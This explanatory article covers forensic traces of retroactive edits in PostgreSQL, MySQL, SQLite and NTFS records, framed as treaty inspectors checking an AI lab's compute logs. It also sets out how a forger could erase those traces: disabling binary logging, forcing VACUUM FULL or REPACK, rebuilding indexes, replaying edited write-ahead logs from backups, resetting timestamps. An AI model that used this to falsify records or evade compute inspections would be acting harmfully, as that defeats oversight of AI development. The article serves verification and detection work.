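# Forensic traces of retroactive editing in logs, databases and file systems

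## Records, retroactive edits and what a forger can reach

When someone changes a digital record after the fact, the system that stores it usually keeps some trace of the change. Digital forensics, the recovery and interpretation of stored data as evidence, is largely the study of such traces. In the case considered here, a laboratory that trains AI models hands over its computing records for March, and in April an inspector has to judge whether anyone changed them the month before.

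Agreements that restrict AI development would depend on records of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for checks that nobody is using chips for prohibited large-scale training. Once a training run is over, an inspector can check it only through records made at the time. Several proposals therefore have inspectors analyse logs from a sample of chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, or test a laboratory's declared workloads against evidence the laboratory cannot tamper with, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

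A retroactive edit is a change, addition or deletion that someone makes to a record after the time the record describes, while presenting the record as original. An open correction, which shows the old value and the date of the change beside the new value, does not count. A trace is any stored data that differs because the edit took place.

### Tables, files and digests

In an invented example, a laboratory records on 3 March that job 48213 used 4,096 chips for 19 days. On 24 March someone changes the number of chips to 512 and leaves the rest of the entry as it was. The job's recorded size falls from 77,824 chip-days to 9,728, an eighth of its real size.

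| | Job | Date of entry | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entry | 48213 | 3 March | 4,096 | 19 |
| After the edit of 24 March | 48213 | 3 March | 512 | 19 |

The laboratory keeps this entry in a database, a collection of data that a dedicated program manages. Most databases arrange their data in tables. *Concepts*, part of the manual for the widely used free database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. Job 48213 is one row. To change it, a user starts a transaction, a group of operations that the database completes entirely or not at all. The last step is the commit. PostgreSQL's *Glossary* defines this as the point at which other users can see the change and the database guarantees that it will survive a system failure. Databases and other programs also write log files, which contain lines of text about events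 such as a failed login. An audit log records what users did, typically the commands they gave.

A database is stored as a set of files. The file system, the part of the operating system that organizes a disk into named files and folders, keeps metadata about each one, including its size, owner, location and timestamps (stored dates and times). NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, has separate timestamps for the last change to a file's contents, the last access, the last change to the metadata, and the file's creation in its present location. These timestamps normally come from the computer's own clock, so they are wrong if the clock is wrong.

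A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest. NIST, the US standards agency, compares the digest to a fingerprint of the file and notes in its glossary that changing a single bit produces a completely different one. An inspector who had a digest of the job list from 20 March could compute a new one in April to check whether the list had changed. The comparison would not show what had changed or who had changed it, and it would be useless if the forger could reach the stored digest, because anyone can compute a new one from the forged list. A digest of the whole file is also little help for a database in daily use, since legitimate work constantly changes the file. In *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving*, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues (2018) judged it nearly impossible to tell malicious changes from legitimate ones at the file level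 without knowing how the database lays out its storage.

### Why storage systems keep extra copies

Storage systems hold a good deal more than the current value of each record. The reasons have to do with crashes, speed and backup.

If the power fails while the database is changing the row for job 48213, the change could be left half-finished. To prevent this, the database records each change in a file called a write-ahead log. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* states that the description of a change must reach the disk before the database writes the change to the data files, which hold the tables. After a crash, the database reads the log and redoes any changes that had not yet reached the tables. The log also saves time. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, from the manual of a commercial version of PostgreSQL, explains that the database need not write every altered part of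 a table to disk at each commit, because it can rebuild those parts from the log. The change to 512 chips therefore exists for a while in both the log and the table.

Databases also copy data for speed. An index is a separate structure that holds values from a table and pointers to their rows, so the database can find a row without reading the whole table. When a user changes a row, PostgreSQL makes a new version and keeps the old one at least until no running transaction can still see it, which allows many people to read and write at once. Databases usually delete a row by marking it as deleted and leaving its contents in place until something else needs the space. Backups and replicas (second servers that maintain a copy of the data) add complete copies.

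Hardly any of these traces are meant to serve as evidence. In *Threats to Privacy in the Forensic Analysis of Database Systems*, Stahlberg, Miklau and Levine (2007) traced the copies that databases make in tables, indexes, logs and temporary storage. They objected to these copies on privacy grounds, because people who delete a medical or financial record expect it to be gone. They added secure deletion to the database system MySQL and argued that such changes slow a database little or not at all. Inspectors can't count on traces that are by-products, because they last only as long as the software happens to preserve them. A new version or a different setting can remove them without anyone meaning to deceive.

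### Four levels of access

How many of these copies a forger can alter depends on the forger's access.

An application user works through the laboratory's own program, such as a web page for booking chips. This user can change job 48213 if the page permits it, but cannot alter the logs, indexes or files.

A database administrator can give the database commands directly and so change any row. Wagner and colleagues assume that the administrator can also disable logging and grant privileges to other users, but has no administrative control of the server's operating system. Those powers are enough to corrupt the most obvious evidence, the logs. *MemTraceDB* (2025), a paper on reconstructing user activity in MySQL, notes that the administrator fully controls the audit logs. It concludes that a privileged attacker can compromise both the audit log and the lower-level transaction logs, and that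 investigators cannot rely on them as their only source.

A system administrator controls the server's operating system and can read and write every file on the server, suspend programs and switch off the system's own logging. In Wagner and colleagues' scheme, this person has no special rights inside the database, but can still alter its tables and logs because they are stored as files. Wagner and colleagues describe covering one's tracks from this position as "somewhat involved but not difficult", although the rest of their paper is about evidence that such a person is likely to miss.

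A storage owner controls every disk, backup and clock, and can alter a disk while the system that normally uses it is switched off. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) calls this dead tampering, in which the forger controls every bit. In live tampering, the forger works on the running system and leaves new traces there by doing so. A storage owner might not need to edit anything, and could in principle set the clock of a spare machine to 3 March, load a backup from the day before and enter job 48213 afresh with 512 chips. The owner would then have to replay three weeks of everybody else's jobs in a believable order, and still couldn't alter copies held by an outside party.

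A laboratory hiding a job from an inspector can give its forger all four of these levels of access, while an employee hiding a job from the laboratory may have only one. A treaty therefore has to account for forgery by the storage owner.

Access to a record can matter more than its technical format. In *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) rated sources of evidence on seven factors, including permissions, file format and the presence of editing software, with 1 for low concern about tampering and 3 for high. One source was a plain text file in which Windows records USB device connections. The file scored 3 for visibility, permissions and editing software on a computer whose user could open and edit it freely, but 1 on each on a managed corporate computer. Vanini and colleagues based the scores on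 judgement, not measurement, and caution that adding them together would have no meaning.

### Through the software or around it

A forger can change job 48213 through the database software or directly in the stored files, and the evidence differs.

If a database administrator runs a command to set the number of chips to 512, the database handles it like any other update. It checks permissions, writes to the write-ahead log, changes the table and updates the indexes. If the audit log is on, the database records the command there too. The table and its indexes agree afterwards, so the forger's remaining problem is the record of the command.

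A system administrator can instead open the database file with another program and overwrite the number. The database receives no command, so its access controls do not apply and its logs do not record the change. But the forger must then do the database's usual bookkeeping by hand. Databases divide their files into pages of fixed size, and each page may have a checksum, a number used to detect damage, which must match the new contents. The database may also have a newer copy of the page in memory that it has not yet written to disk.

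Wagner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary shipping company. A bribed system administrator, who has no access to the database itself, runs a script that overwrites every order for Seattle with empty bytes. The audit log records two ordinary deletions, of a chair for New York and a chair for Detroit, and nothing about Seattle. But the index of cities still has an entry for Seattle, which points to a blank gap in the table. A normal deletion would have left the old row there, marked as deleted, at least until a new row took the space. Similarly, if the laboratory's database had an index on chip counts, a direct edit could leave job 48213 listed under 4,096.

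The paper acknowledges that a careful administrator could also alter the index, but predicts that this would create further inconsistencies there, because the index's parts depend on one another. That prediction needs testing, and how well it holds will depend as much on the forger's patience as on the database.

### What an inspector can find

The inspector's search can end in three ways: no trace, a trace with an innocent explanation, or a trace that only an edit explains.

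Finding no trace is the hardest result to interpret. The record may be honest, or a forger may have known which traces an edit leaves and had the access and time to alter them. The traces of an edit may also have expired, since systems routinely delete old log files and reuse the space of deleted rows. Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how investigators reconstruct events from digital evidence, found little work on how long traces persist, or on how to tell whether data are missing because of settings, tampering or time. A clean result in April therefore counts in the laboratory's favour only to the extent that an edit on 24 March would have left traces that survived until then and that the laboratory could not have removed.

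Suspicious traces can have many innocent causes. Breitinger and colleagues list clocks that drift with temperature, crashes that cut logs short, software bugs that write wrong times, and overloaded machines that fail to log events. A file date of 1 January 1970 may be forged, or it may mean that no program set the timestamp, because Unix systems count time from that day. *Trouble With Time* (2026), a study of the dates inside Windows programs, notes that a team may repeatedly stamp the same old date on its software if it builds on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and restores the same saved copy before each build.

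Migration, the transfer of data to a new system, can look worse than any of these. Suppose the laboratory moved its files to a new server on 20 March. Portland State University's *Timeline Analysis* explains that copying a file on NTFS preserves the time of its last content change but sets its creation time to when it arrived in the new location. A job list last edited on 3 March would therefore have a creation date more than two weeks after its last change. The inspector can disregard this pattern if every file from the old server shows it and the laboratory can document the move, but the migration is a poor explanation if only the job list shows it.

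An inspector often has to compare two sources to find a trace that only an edit explains. In another paper, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues matched the rows in a database's storage against its audit log. Their example log has two commands, one that adds a row and one that changes a row, and both agree with storage. But storage also contains a deleted row whose deletion isn't in the log. Somebody either deleted the row while the log was off or removed the command from the log later, though an inspector would first want to rule out a fault that interrupted logging.

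A trace is therefore placed in this last class only when the other explanations fail, and Breitinger and colleagues stress that several different histories can produce the same stored data. Independent evidence narrows them down. Vanini and colleagues use a strength-of-evidence scale, the C-Scale, on which a conclusion is stronger when several independent sources agree and those sources are hard to tamper with. Suppose a laboratory maintains that the figure for job 48213 was always 512 chips, but a backup from 10 March has 4,096. The difference would be hard to explain by a clock fault, and an old version of the row that also has 4,096 would strengthen the case. Two files controlled by the same administrator add less than they seem to, since one person could have altered both.

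### Second-order traces

A forger who tries to remove or alter a trace may leave another one, called a second-order trace. Suppose the laboratory also keeps its job list as a text file on a Windows computer, and the forger changes the number there on 24 March. The file system sets the time of the last content change to 24 March, so the forger uses a small tool to set it back to 3 March. On NTFS, resetting that time automatically updates another timestamp, which records the last change to the file's metadata. The file's contents now appear unchanged since 3 March, but its metadata was last changed on 24 March.

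This proves little by itself, because renaming the file can have the same effect. It is much harder to explain away alongside signs that someone ran a timestamp tool that afternoon, and a forger who wants to remove those signs has to run more software on the same machine, which can leave more traces. Students who attempted such forgeries for *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering* ran into this problem, and one left the remaining traces because removing them seemed "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". A storage owner who alters the disk from another computer avoids much of this problem, since the system under inspection is not running and cannot log the work. The forged data must still agree with everything else on the disk.

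## What a database keeps after a row is changed

Suppose the laboratory keeps its job list in PostgreSQL, and a database administrator makes the edit of 24 March with an ordinary update. How long the old figure of 4,096 chips lasts depends on the settings, how busy the server is and what the administrator does next. The retention times below assume default settings, nearly all of which an administrator can change.

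### Inside a page

PostgreSQL stores a table in pages, usually of 8 kB each. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Page Layout*, each page begins with a 24-byte header. The header's first field gives the write-ahead log position of the last change to the page, and the second holds the page's checksum if the database uses checksums. The header is followed by the row directory, a list of four-byte entries that each give the location and length of one row. Rows fill the page from the end backwards, so the free space lies between the directory and the rows.

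Each row also has its own header, 23 bytes long on most machines. It contains the number of the transaction that created this version of the row, the number of any transaction that deleted or replaced it, and a pointer to the newer version. PostgreSQL assigns transaction numbers in increasing order, so they show which of two changes began first even if the computer's clock was wrong.

Other databases use a similar layout. Wagner, Rasin and Grier (2015), in *Database forensic analysis through internal structure carving*, loaded invented data into eight systems, including Oracle, MySQL, SQL Server and SQLite, and compared the stored bytes as the data changed. All eight had a header, a row directory and row data, but they marked deleted rows differently. PostgreSQL and MySQL mark the page header and the row, SQL Server removes the row's address from the directory, and SQLite removes the row's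 internal identifier. In each case the row's values stay in place, so carving (reading records directly from raw storage) can recover them.

### From the command to the commit

Suppose the laboratory's database handles 8,000 data-changing transactions a day, and transaction 732,000 entered job 48213 on 3 March. By 24 March the transaction counter has reached 900,000, and the administrator's update becomes transaction 900,000.

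When a transaction updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row, on the same page if there is room and on another page if there isn't. In the old version's header, it records the transaction's number and a pointer to the new version.

| Version of job 48213 | Created by transaction | Replaced by transaction | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 732,000 | 900,000 | 4,096 |
| New | 900,000 | none | 512 |

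The website boringSQL shows this pattern in a real database page. The old version has the number of the transaction that replaced it and a pointer to the new version, which is a few entries further on. An ordinary query returns only the new version, but anyone who reads the page directly sees both.

According to *Routine Vacuuming* in the PostgreSQL manual, an update does not immediately remove the old version of a row. Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2015 that PostgreSQL instead overwrites the old values when the new ones take up no more space, but in a later paper the same group listed PostgreSQL among the databases that generally avoid overwriting.

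PostgreSQL also records the change in the write-ahead log. Each log entry has a log sequence number, which PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals* defines as a byte offset into the log that increases with every new entry. PostgreSQL's *pg_lsn Type* gives 16/B374D848 as an example of such a number. PostgreSQL copies the number into the page header and, as training material from Postgres Pro explains, uses it to ensure that the log entry reaches the disk before the changed page does. An inspector can therefore use the number in a page's header to find the place in the log where there should be an entry about that page.

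Removing the entry from the log is much harder for a forger than overwriting it with a different one of the same length. According to a guide from Tessl, each entry's header includes its length, its transaction number, the position of the previous entry and a checksum. If the forger removes an entry and closes the gap, every later entry moves, and the positions in page headers all over the database no longer match. The entries of one transaction may also be scattered among those of others, including transactions in other databases on the same server. Overwriting the entry requires only a new checksum for that entry, which anyone can compute because it involves no secret key.

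When the administrator commits, PostgreSQL adds an entry with the clock time to the log and separately records that transaction 900,000 succeeded. A setting that is off by default makes it also store the time of each commit in a separate file. PostgreSQL keeps these records for roughly the last 200 million transactions, which is 68 years at 8,000 transactions a day but a little over two days at 1,000 a second. Databases measure most of their retention windows in transactions, rows or bytes, so converting them into days requires knowing how busy the server was.

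### Checkpoint and cleanup

The log entry is usually the first trace to disappear. At a checkpoint, PostgreSQL writes all changed pages to disk, so it no longer needs the older part of the log to recover from a crash. According to PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration*, checkpoints happen every five minutes by default, or sooner if the log is about to exceed 1 GB. PostgreSQL then deletes the old log files, which are normally 16 MB each, or renames them for reuse. According to interdb.jp's *WAL Segment Files Management*, it keeps between 80 MB and 1 GB of log files by default.

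Renaming a file does not erase it, so the entry for job 48213 can remain in a renamed file until new entries overwrite it. That might take days on a quiet server but takes minutes on a busy one. An inspector who arrives in April can therefore expect to find the entry only if the laboratory archives its log. With archiving on, PostgreSQL does not reuse a log file until a copy exists elsewhere.

An archived log can contain more than the change itself. By default, PostgreSQL copies an entire page into the log the first time that page changes after a checkpoint, to guard against half-written pages. If the update to job 48213 was the first such change to its page, the log contains a copy of the whole page, including the old version of the row with its 4,096 chips.

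The old version in the table can disappear when PostgreSQL tidies a single page during normal use, typically because the page is running short of space. PostgreSQL's *Heap-Only Tuples (HOT)* notes that this can happen even during a query that only reads. An inspector who first browses the job list in the live database could therefore cause the evidence to be removed. In *Database Forensic Analysis with DBCarver*, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues (2017) require investigators to copy the storage first and never start the copy in the original database software, because that might change the copy.

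The more thorough way is vacuum, PostgreSQL's routine cleanup of whole tables. By default it starts automatically once the number of updated or deleted rows passes a threshold, which PostgreSQL's *Automatic Vacuuming* sets at 50 rows plus 20% of the table:

threshold = 50 + 0.2 × (rows in the table)

A job list of 10,000 rows would reach the vacuum threshold after 2,050 changes. If the laboratory corrects 40 entries a day, that takes about seven weeks, so the old version of job 48213 could well still be there in April, although a large number of new rows can also start a vacuum. The threshold used to grow with the table without limit, but since version 18 it has been capped at 100 million rows, according to postgresqlco.nf's *autovacuum_vacuum_max_threshold*.

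Vacuuming frees the space used by old row versions for new rows but usually doesn't shrink the file. Fragments of old rows may remain in the free space for a while.

A forger does not have to wait for any of this. A database administrator can start a vacuum by hand or run VACUUM FULL, which writes a complete new copy of the table without the dead rows. VACUUM FULL may be noticed, because nobody else can use the table until it finishes. PostgreSQL 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) announced on 19 November, has a command called REPACK (CONCURRENTLY) that does the same job while other people keep reading and writing. A forger can use it to discard every old row version during working hours.

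Rewriting the table leaves traces of its own. According to a comment in PostgreSQL's source file *repack.c*, the command copies the rows into a new file and then drops the old one. The table's file is therefore newer than it should be, and the dropped file, which contains 4,096, may remain on the disk. Administrators also rewrite tables for ordinary reasons, so an inspector would want to know whether this laboratory did so regularly or only on the afternoon of 24 March.

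### Stale index entries

An index keeps its values in sorted order so that the database can search it quickly. When a value changes, the new one belongs elsewhere in that order, so the database adds an entry there instead of overwriting the old one. Wagner and colleagues concluded in their 2015 paper that a change to an indexed column stays visible much longer, on average, in the index than in the table.

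They later traced the process in Oracle by deleting the row for an employee with ID number 222 and examining the stored pages after each step. The table page soon had a deletion mark on the row, but the index page still had 222 with no mark. The number was still in both places after they had forced the changed pages to disk and run enough queries to flush the old copies from memory. It disappeared only when they rebuilt the table and the index. In a second trial, they changed a value from 888 to JAY, and the index then held both values.

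PostgreSQL behaves similarly if the laboratory has an index on the number of chips. After the update, the index contains an entry for 512 and another for 4,096, which points to the old version of the row. Single-page cleanup does not remove the old entry because it works within one table page and never touches the indexes, according to an article on the technology site Habr. A vacuum of the whole table may also leave the entry if the job list rarely changes, since a single forgery creates very few dead rows. According to PostgreSQL's *VACUUM*, the command normally skips the indexes in such a table because removing so few entries does not justify searching every index.

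An index entry contains only a value and a pointer, so an entry for 4,096 doesn't identify the job by itself. But an update that changes an indexed column adds new entries for the row to all its ordinary indexes and leaves the old ones behind. If the laboratory also has an index on job numbers, that index has a stale entry for 48213 with the same pointer as the stale entry for 4,096. An inspector can match the pointers to recover the combination "job 48213, 4,096 chips" after the row itself has gone. The match is reliable while the entries last, because PostgreSQL doesn't reuse a place in the row directory until no index refers to it, as Postgres Pro's course on vacuum describes.

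If no index covers the chips column and the page has room for the new version, PostgreSQL adds no index entry and finds the new version by following the pointer from the old one. The existence of the most durable copy of the old figure therefore depends on whether the laboratory's programmers indexed the column, a decision they probably made for speed.

### MySQL, Oracle and SQLite

MySQL normally stores its tables using InnoDB. To update a row, InnoDB first copies the old values to an undo log and then changes the row in place. Each row has two hidden fields, one with the number of the last transaction to change it and one that points to the undo log. InnoDB uses the log to cancel unfinished transactions and to show the old values to users who started reading before the change. A background process removes each entry once it is no longer needed, often within seconds.

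InnoDB also has a redo log, which serves the same purpose as PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. Its default capacity is 100 MB, and InnoDB continually reuses the space. MySQL also writes a binary log, which administrators use to keep replicas up to date and to restore a database to a chosen moment. By default, this log contains each changed row as it was before and after the change, and MySQL keeps it for 30 days. The record of an edit made on 24 March would last until about 23 April. An administrator with the right privileges can delete the files earlier, or turn off binary logging for a single session and make the edit in that session. An edit made with logging off never reaches the replicas, which still have the old value, 4,096.

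Wagner and colleagues observed in 2015 that Oracle overwrites a row in place if the new value fits. It keeps the old value in undo storage. Unlike PostgreSQL, Oracle writes its redo log to a fixed group of files and returns to the first when the last is full, as Laurenz Albe explained in a mailing-list post, *Re: wal segment size* (2025). The history therefore survives for long only if the company archives the files.

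SQLite, the small database inside most phones and web browsers, has no server or user accounts, so anyone who can write to the database file has the powers of both a database administrator and a system administrator. In its write-ahead mode, SQLite appends each changed page to a second file and copies the pages back into the database when that file reaches about 1,000 pages. It then starts writing from the beginning of the second file again without clearing it, so several older versions of the same page can remain there. When deletions empty a page in the database itself, SQLite adds it to a list of free pages and by default does not wipe it.

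| Trace | What it reveals about job 48213 | Default retention window | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL: write-ahead log entry | The change, its transaction number and commit time | Until 80 MB to 1 GB of newer log has replaced it | Deletion or reuse of the file after a checkpoint |
| PostgreSQL: old row version | The figure 4,096 and the replacing transaction | Until changes reach 50 rows plus 20% of the table, or sooner | Tidying of the page, vacuum or a table rewrite |
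| PostgreSQL: stale index entry | The figure 4,096 and the old row's position | Until a vacuum that includes the indexes | Vacuum, or a rebuilt index |
| PostgreSQL: transaction number of the current row | When, in order, someone wrote the figure 512 | As long as this version exists | A later update, or reloading the table |
| PostgreSQL: separate file of commit times | Date and time of the change | None unless switched on, then about 200 million transactions | Routine removal of old transaction data |
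| InnoDB: undo log | The figure 4,096 | Until no transaction needs it | Background removal |
| InnoDB: redo log | The bytes that changed | 100 MB of changes | Reuse of the space |
| MySQL: binary log | The row before and after | 30 days | Expiry or deletion by an administrator |
| SQLite: write-ahead file | Older versions of the whole page | Until newer pages overwrite them | Reuse, or removal of the file when the last program closes the database |
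| SQLite: free pages | Rows that stood on the page | No set limit | Reuse of the page or a rebuild of the file |

### Reading old commands from the InnoDB redo log

An administrator who has switched off the binary log and the audit log may forget the redo log, or may be unable to run the database without it. Peter Frühwirt, Peter Kieseberg, Edgar Weippl and colleagues relied on this log in *InnoDB Database Forensics: Reconstructing Data Manipulation Queries from Redo Logs* (2012). Its entries describe changes to numbered pages in a compact binary form and don't contain the text of commands, so the team first had to work out that form and then read MySQL's table definition files to learn which bytes belonged to which column. Their prototype then turned log entries back into insert, update and delete statements.

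An update is the hardest of these to rebuild, because a useful reconstruction needs the old value as well as the new one. InnoDB saves the old value in the undo log, which is stored in database pages. It records changes to those pages in the redo log, as it does for other pages, so the redo log also contains the old value, 4,096.

Frühwirt and colleagues argued that the method is useful against administrators, who can easily doctor an ordinary audit log but would struggle to change the redo log undetected. That holds for administrators who work only through the database, but a system administrator can edit the redo files. The more common problem is that the log is soon overwritten. With 100 MB of space, a database that writes 10 kB of log a second overwrites everything in under three hours, so the method suits an investigator who seizes the server the same day. MySQL has also changed since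 2012, and version 8.0 removed the separate definition files that the prototype relied on.

### Entries out of order

A forger can type any date into a row, but the database assigns the transaction number. After the edit, job 48213 has an entry date of 3 March but a transaction number of 900,000, while the other entries of 3 March have numbers near 732,000. An inspector can date transaction 900,000 from rows that the laboratory entered honestly around the same time, or from the log. The online guide *Write-Ahead Logging* quotes the source code for PostgreSQL's checkpoint records, which contain a log position, the next transaction number and the clock time.

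This trace lasts longer than most. PostgreSQL eventually marks old rows as "frozen", which makes them visible to every transaction. Versions before 9.4 replaced the row's transaction number when they did this, but newer versions only set a flag and keep the number, in the words of the manual, "for possible forensic use". The number also survives VACUUM FULL. However, transaction numbers have 32 bits and start again after about 4 billion, after which the number alone no longer identifies a date. The example laboratory would need more than a thousand years to reach that point, whereas a server with 1,000 transactions a second would reach it in 50 days.

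Order is even more useful for detecting an entry that someone has added. Suppose the laboratory has to explain its electricity use in early March, and on 24 March it adds a record of a harmless job that never ran. The database normally numbers jobs from a counter. If the counter stands at 49,020, the invented job becomes 49,021, with a date three weeks earlier than those of the jobs numbered just before it. Cancelled transactions often leave gaps in the series, so the forger can avoid this by choosing an unused number, such as 48,219, but the row will still have a transaction number from 24 March.

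Physical position gives a third ordering. Databases usually append new rows to pages that have room, and Wagner and colleagues' 2015 paper uses storage order to infer insertion order. An invented job dated 3 March may therefore sit on a page full of jobs from 24 March. Position is weaker evidence than the transaction number because a new row can also take an old row's space anywhere in the table. Fujii (2026) clarified in PostgreSQL's documentation that commands such as REPACK can change the rows' positions, so a rewritten table may have lost its original order.

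All three orderings can mislead. If someone in accounts had added a cost code to job 48213 on 24 March, PostgreSQL would have written a new version of the row with the same transaction number as the forgery, and only the old version or the log could show which column changed. Moving the database to a new server by exporting and reloading it gives every row a recent number. A database administrator could do this deliberately so that the forged row's number no longer stood out among 10,000 others, and the inspector would then need a reason to believe the move was genuine.

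### Editing the file directly

Everything so far applies to a forger who used SQL, the language used to give commands to a database. A system administrator can instead change the table's file directly. With the database shut down, the administrator finds the right page and replaces the bytes for 4,096 with those for 512, which take up the same space if the column holds ordinary integers. If the page has a checksum, the administrator computes a new one.

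The result lacks the traces an inspector would look for after an SQL edit. The row still has transaction number 732,000 and no old version beside it, and the page header still points to the last legitimate change in the log. Most of the remaining evidence is in other copies of the value.

| | Edit through SQL | Direct edit of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Application user (if the program permits it) or database administrator | System administrator or storage owner |
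| Write-ahead log | Has an entry for the change | Has no entry for the change |
| Transaction number of the row | 900,000 | 732,000 |
| Old version in the page | Present until cleanup | Absent |
| Index on chips | Has 512, and 4,096 until cleanup | Has only 4,096 |
| Replica that follows the log | Has 512 | Has 4,096 at first |

The disagreement between table and index is the best known of these signs. A forger who is also a database administrator can remove it by rebuilding the index from the table, which takes one command in PostgreSQL. The new index will match the table, including any forged values. Wagner and colleagues' prediction that tampering with an index creates further inconsistencies holds for a forger who edits the index by hand, because writing 512 over 4,096 would leave the entry in the wrong place in the sorted order. A rebuild leaves only a newer index file and a burst of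 log entries, and administrators also rebuild indexes for ordinary reasons.

The difference between the replica and the primary may not last either. After the next checkpoint, the first legitimate change to any row on the forged page makes PostgreSQL copy the whole page, including the false 512, into the log. A replica that applies the log then replaces its own correct page with the forged one, without any further work by the forger. But if the laboratory archives its log, the archive will contain direct evidence of the forgery: the original entry of 3 March with 4,096 chips, a later copy of the page with 512, and no entry in between that changes the number.

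To remove that evidence, the forger needs control of the archive and the backups, which requires a storage owner's access. The forger could start from the backup of 2 March, change 4,096 to 512 in the log entry that first recorded the job, make the same change in every later copy of the page in the log, compute the new checksums, and let PostgreSQL replay the log. The replay would rebuild three weeks of history with the original transaction numbers, log positions and commit times, and rebuilding the index on the chips column would correct the figure there. The forger wouldn't have to set the clock back to get the right times inside the database, but the new database files would still have the wrong dates in the file system.

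## What file systems, snapshots and log files keep

The dates of a database's files are one kind of evidence outside the database. The laboratory may also have snapshots (saved views of a whole file system at one moment) and log files from the days around the edit. A database administrator often has no control over either.

In the examples below, the laboratory keeps its job list both in PostgreSQL on a Linux server and in a text file on a Windows computer. Nobody should have changed the list since 3 March, but at about 3 p.m. on 24 March, the forger changes job 48213 from 4,096 chips to 512 in both places.

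### File dates on NTFS

NTFS describes each file in an entry in the master file table. An entry is commonly 1,024 bytes long and also holds the file's contents if they fit (Minnaard, 2014, *Timestomping NTFS*). When someone deletes a file, NTFS marks its entry as free for reuse (Microsoft, *Master File Table (Local File Systems)*). An examiner can often read the old entry until NTFS reuses it for another file.

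Each entry has two sets of four timestamps, a main set for the file and a name set for the file's name. The main set changes as people work on the file, and Windows shows most of it in the file's properties. NTFS copies the main set into the name set when someone creates the file, and again only when the file's name or folder changes. *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability* (Palmbach and Breitinger, 2020) describes both sets in detail.

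| Text file with the job list | Main set: created | Main set: contents changed | Name set: created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched since 3 March | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Edited on 24 March, main set put back | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Replaced by a new file on 24 March, main set put back | 3 March | 3 March | 24 March |

The comparison can therefore show that a file was replaced, but not that the existing file was edited. Some programs save every change as a new file under the old name, so editing a file in them also replaces it.

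The two sets can also disagree for innocent reasons. Minnaard notes that moving a file from one file system to another can carry its old creation time into a new entry. Galhuber and Luh found in *Time for Truth* that ordinary applications can also make timestamps depart from the expected pattern. Agreement proves little, because some forgery tools can make the two sets match. Windows also lets programs set the time of the last metadata change, so that time reveals a forgery only if the forger's tool leaves it unchanged.

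Each folder keeps another copy of its files' timestamps. One file can have up to 16 timestamps in all, according to *NTFS Analysis*, part of the manual for the forensic tool Velociraptor. Minnaard found that the folder's copy follows the main set, so the extra timestamps are less independent than their number suggests.

The master file table is itself a file, and its creation time shows when someone formatted the disk. Portland State University's *NTFS Analysis* points out that this time does not change in normal operation. If the laboratory moved its records to a newly formatted disk on 26 March, the file system would be newer than most of the files on it, and an inspector would ask for the old disk.

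### The two NTFS journals

A file system keeps a journal of its recent changes. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the journal as a log of the difference between two states of the file system. NTFS has two journals, for different purposes.

$LogFile is the NTFS equivalent of a database's write-ahead log. Before NTFS changes a file's metadata, it records in $LogFile how to redo and undo the change. This journal does not record the contents of most files, but if a file is small enough to fit in its master file table entry, its old text can appear in the undo data. The guide *NTFS Forensics* explains that every entry has a sequence number, which always increases. When the journal is full, NTFS starts writing again from the beginning. Palmbach and Breitinger put its usual size at 64 MB or less, which holds two to three hours of normal use.

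The change journal, $UsnJrnl, lets search and backup programs find which files have changed. Each record has a file name, a time and one or more reasons for the change, and the record's number is its position in bytes from the start of the journal. Microsoft's *Change Journal Records* says the journal shows that a file changed but does not hold enough information to reverse the change.

If the forger opens the text file, overwrites the number, resets the file's date and closes the file, Microsoft's NTFS writes three records. The first gives the reason "data overwrite", the second adds "basic info change" (which covers timestamps) and the third adds "close". All three are timestamped on the afternoon of 24 March, whatever date the file now shows. The records don't show whether the forger changed one number or fifty, because repeated writes of the same kind produce no new record until someone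 closes the file.

The journals are most useful together. Uijtewaal and van Prooijen (2016), in *UsnJrnl Parsing for File System History*, created and deleted a file called secret.txt on a small test disk, then did the same with password.txt. The second file reused the first one's entry in the master file table, leaving only the name password.txt there. The change journal still had ten records for each file, including the time of each deletion, and $LogFile had the eight low-level steps in the deletion of secret.txt. $LogFile doesn't date its transactions, so the team took the times from the change journal.

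That test disk was only 10 MB and held almost nothing else. The practitioner's guide *Correlating NTFS $LogFile and $UsnJrnl* says the change journal on a working computer is typically 32 MB and warns that on a busy server it may span only hours or minutes. Records in Uijtewaal and van Prooijen's test took roughly 80 to 104 bytes each, so 32 MB holds about 330,000 of them. A server that adds ten records a second fills that in a little over nine hours. In the forum thread *Journal sizes*, the developer of a file-search program reported that 128 MB held about three days of changes on one machine. At that rate, 32 MB would hold about 18 hours. Some disks have no change journal until someone switches it on, as Uijtewaal and van Prooijen had to do for their external disk.

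By April, both journals have probably lost their records of the edit. But each file's entry in the master file table keeps the numbers of the last $LogFile entry and the last change-journal record about that file. Like PostgreSQL's transaction numbers, these show the order of changes without relying on a clock. If the laboratory's computer wrote change records as fast as that developer's, its change-journal number would rise by about 0.94 billion in three weeks. Files last changed on 3 March might have numbers near 5.00 billion, while the forged job list, though dated 3 March, would have one near 5.94 billion.

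An administrator could also have caused this by changing the permissions of the whole folder on 24 March, in which case the neighbouring files would have similar numbers.

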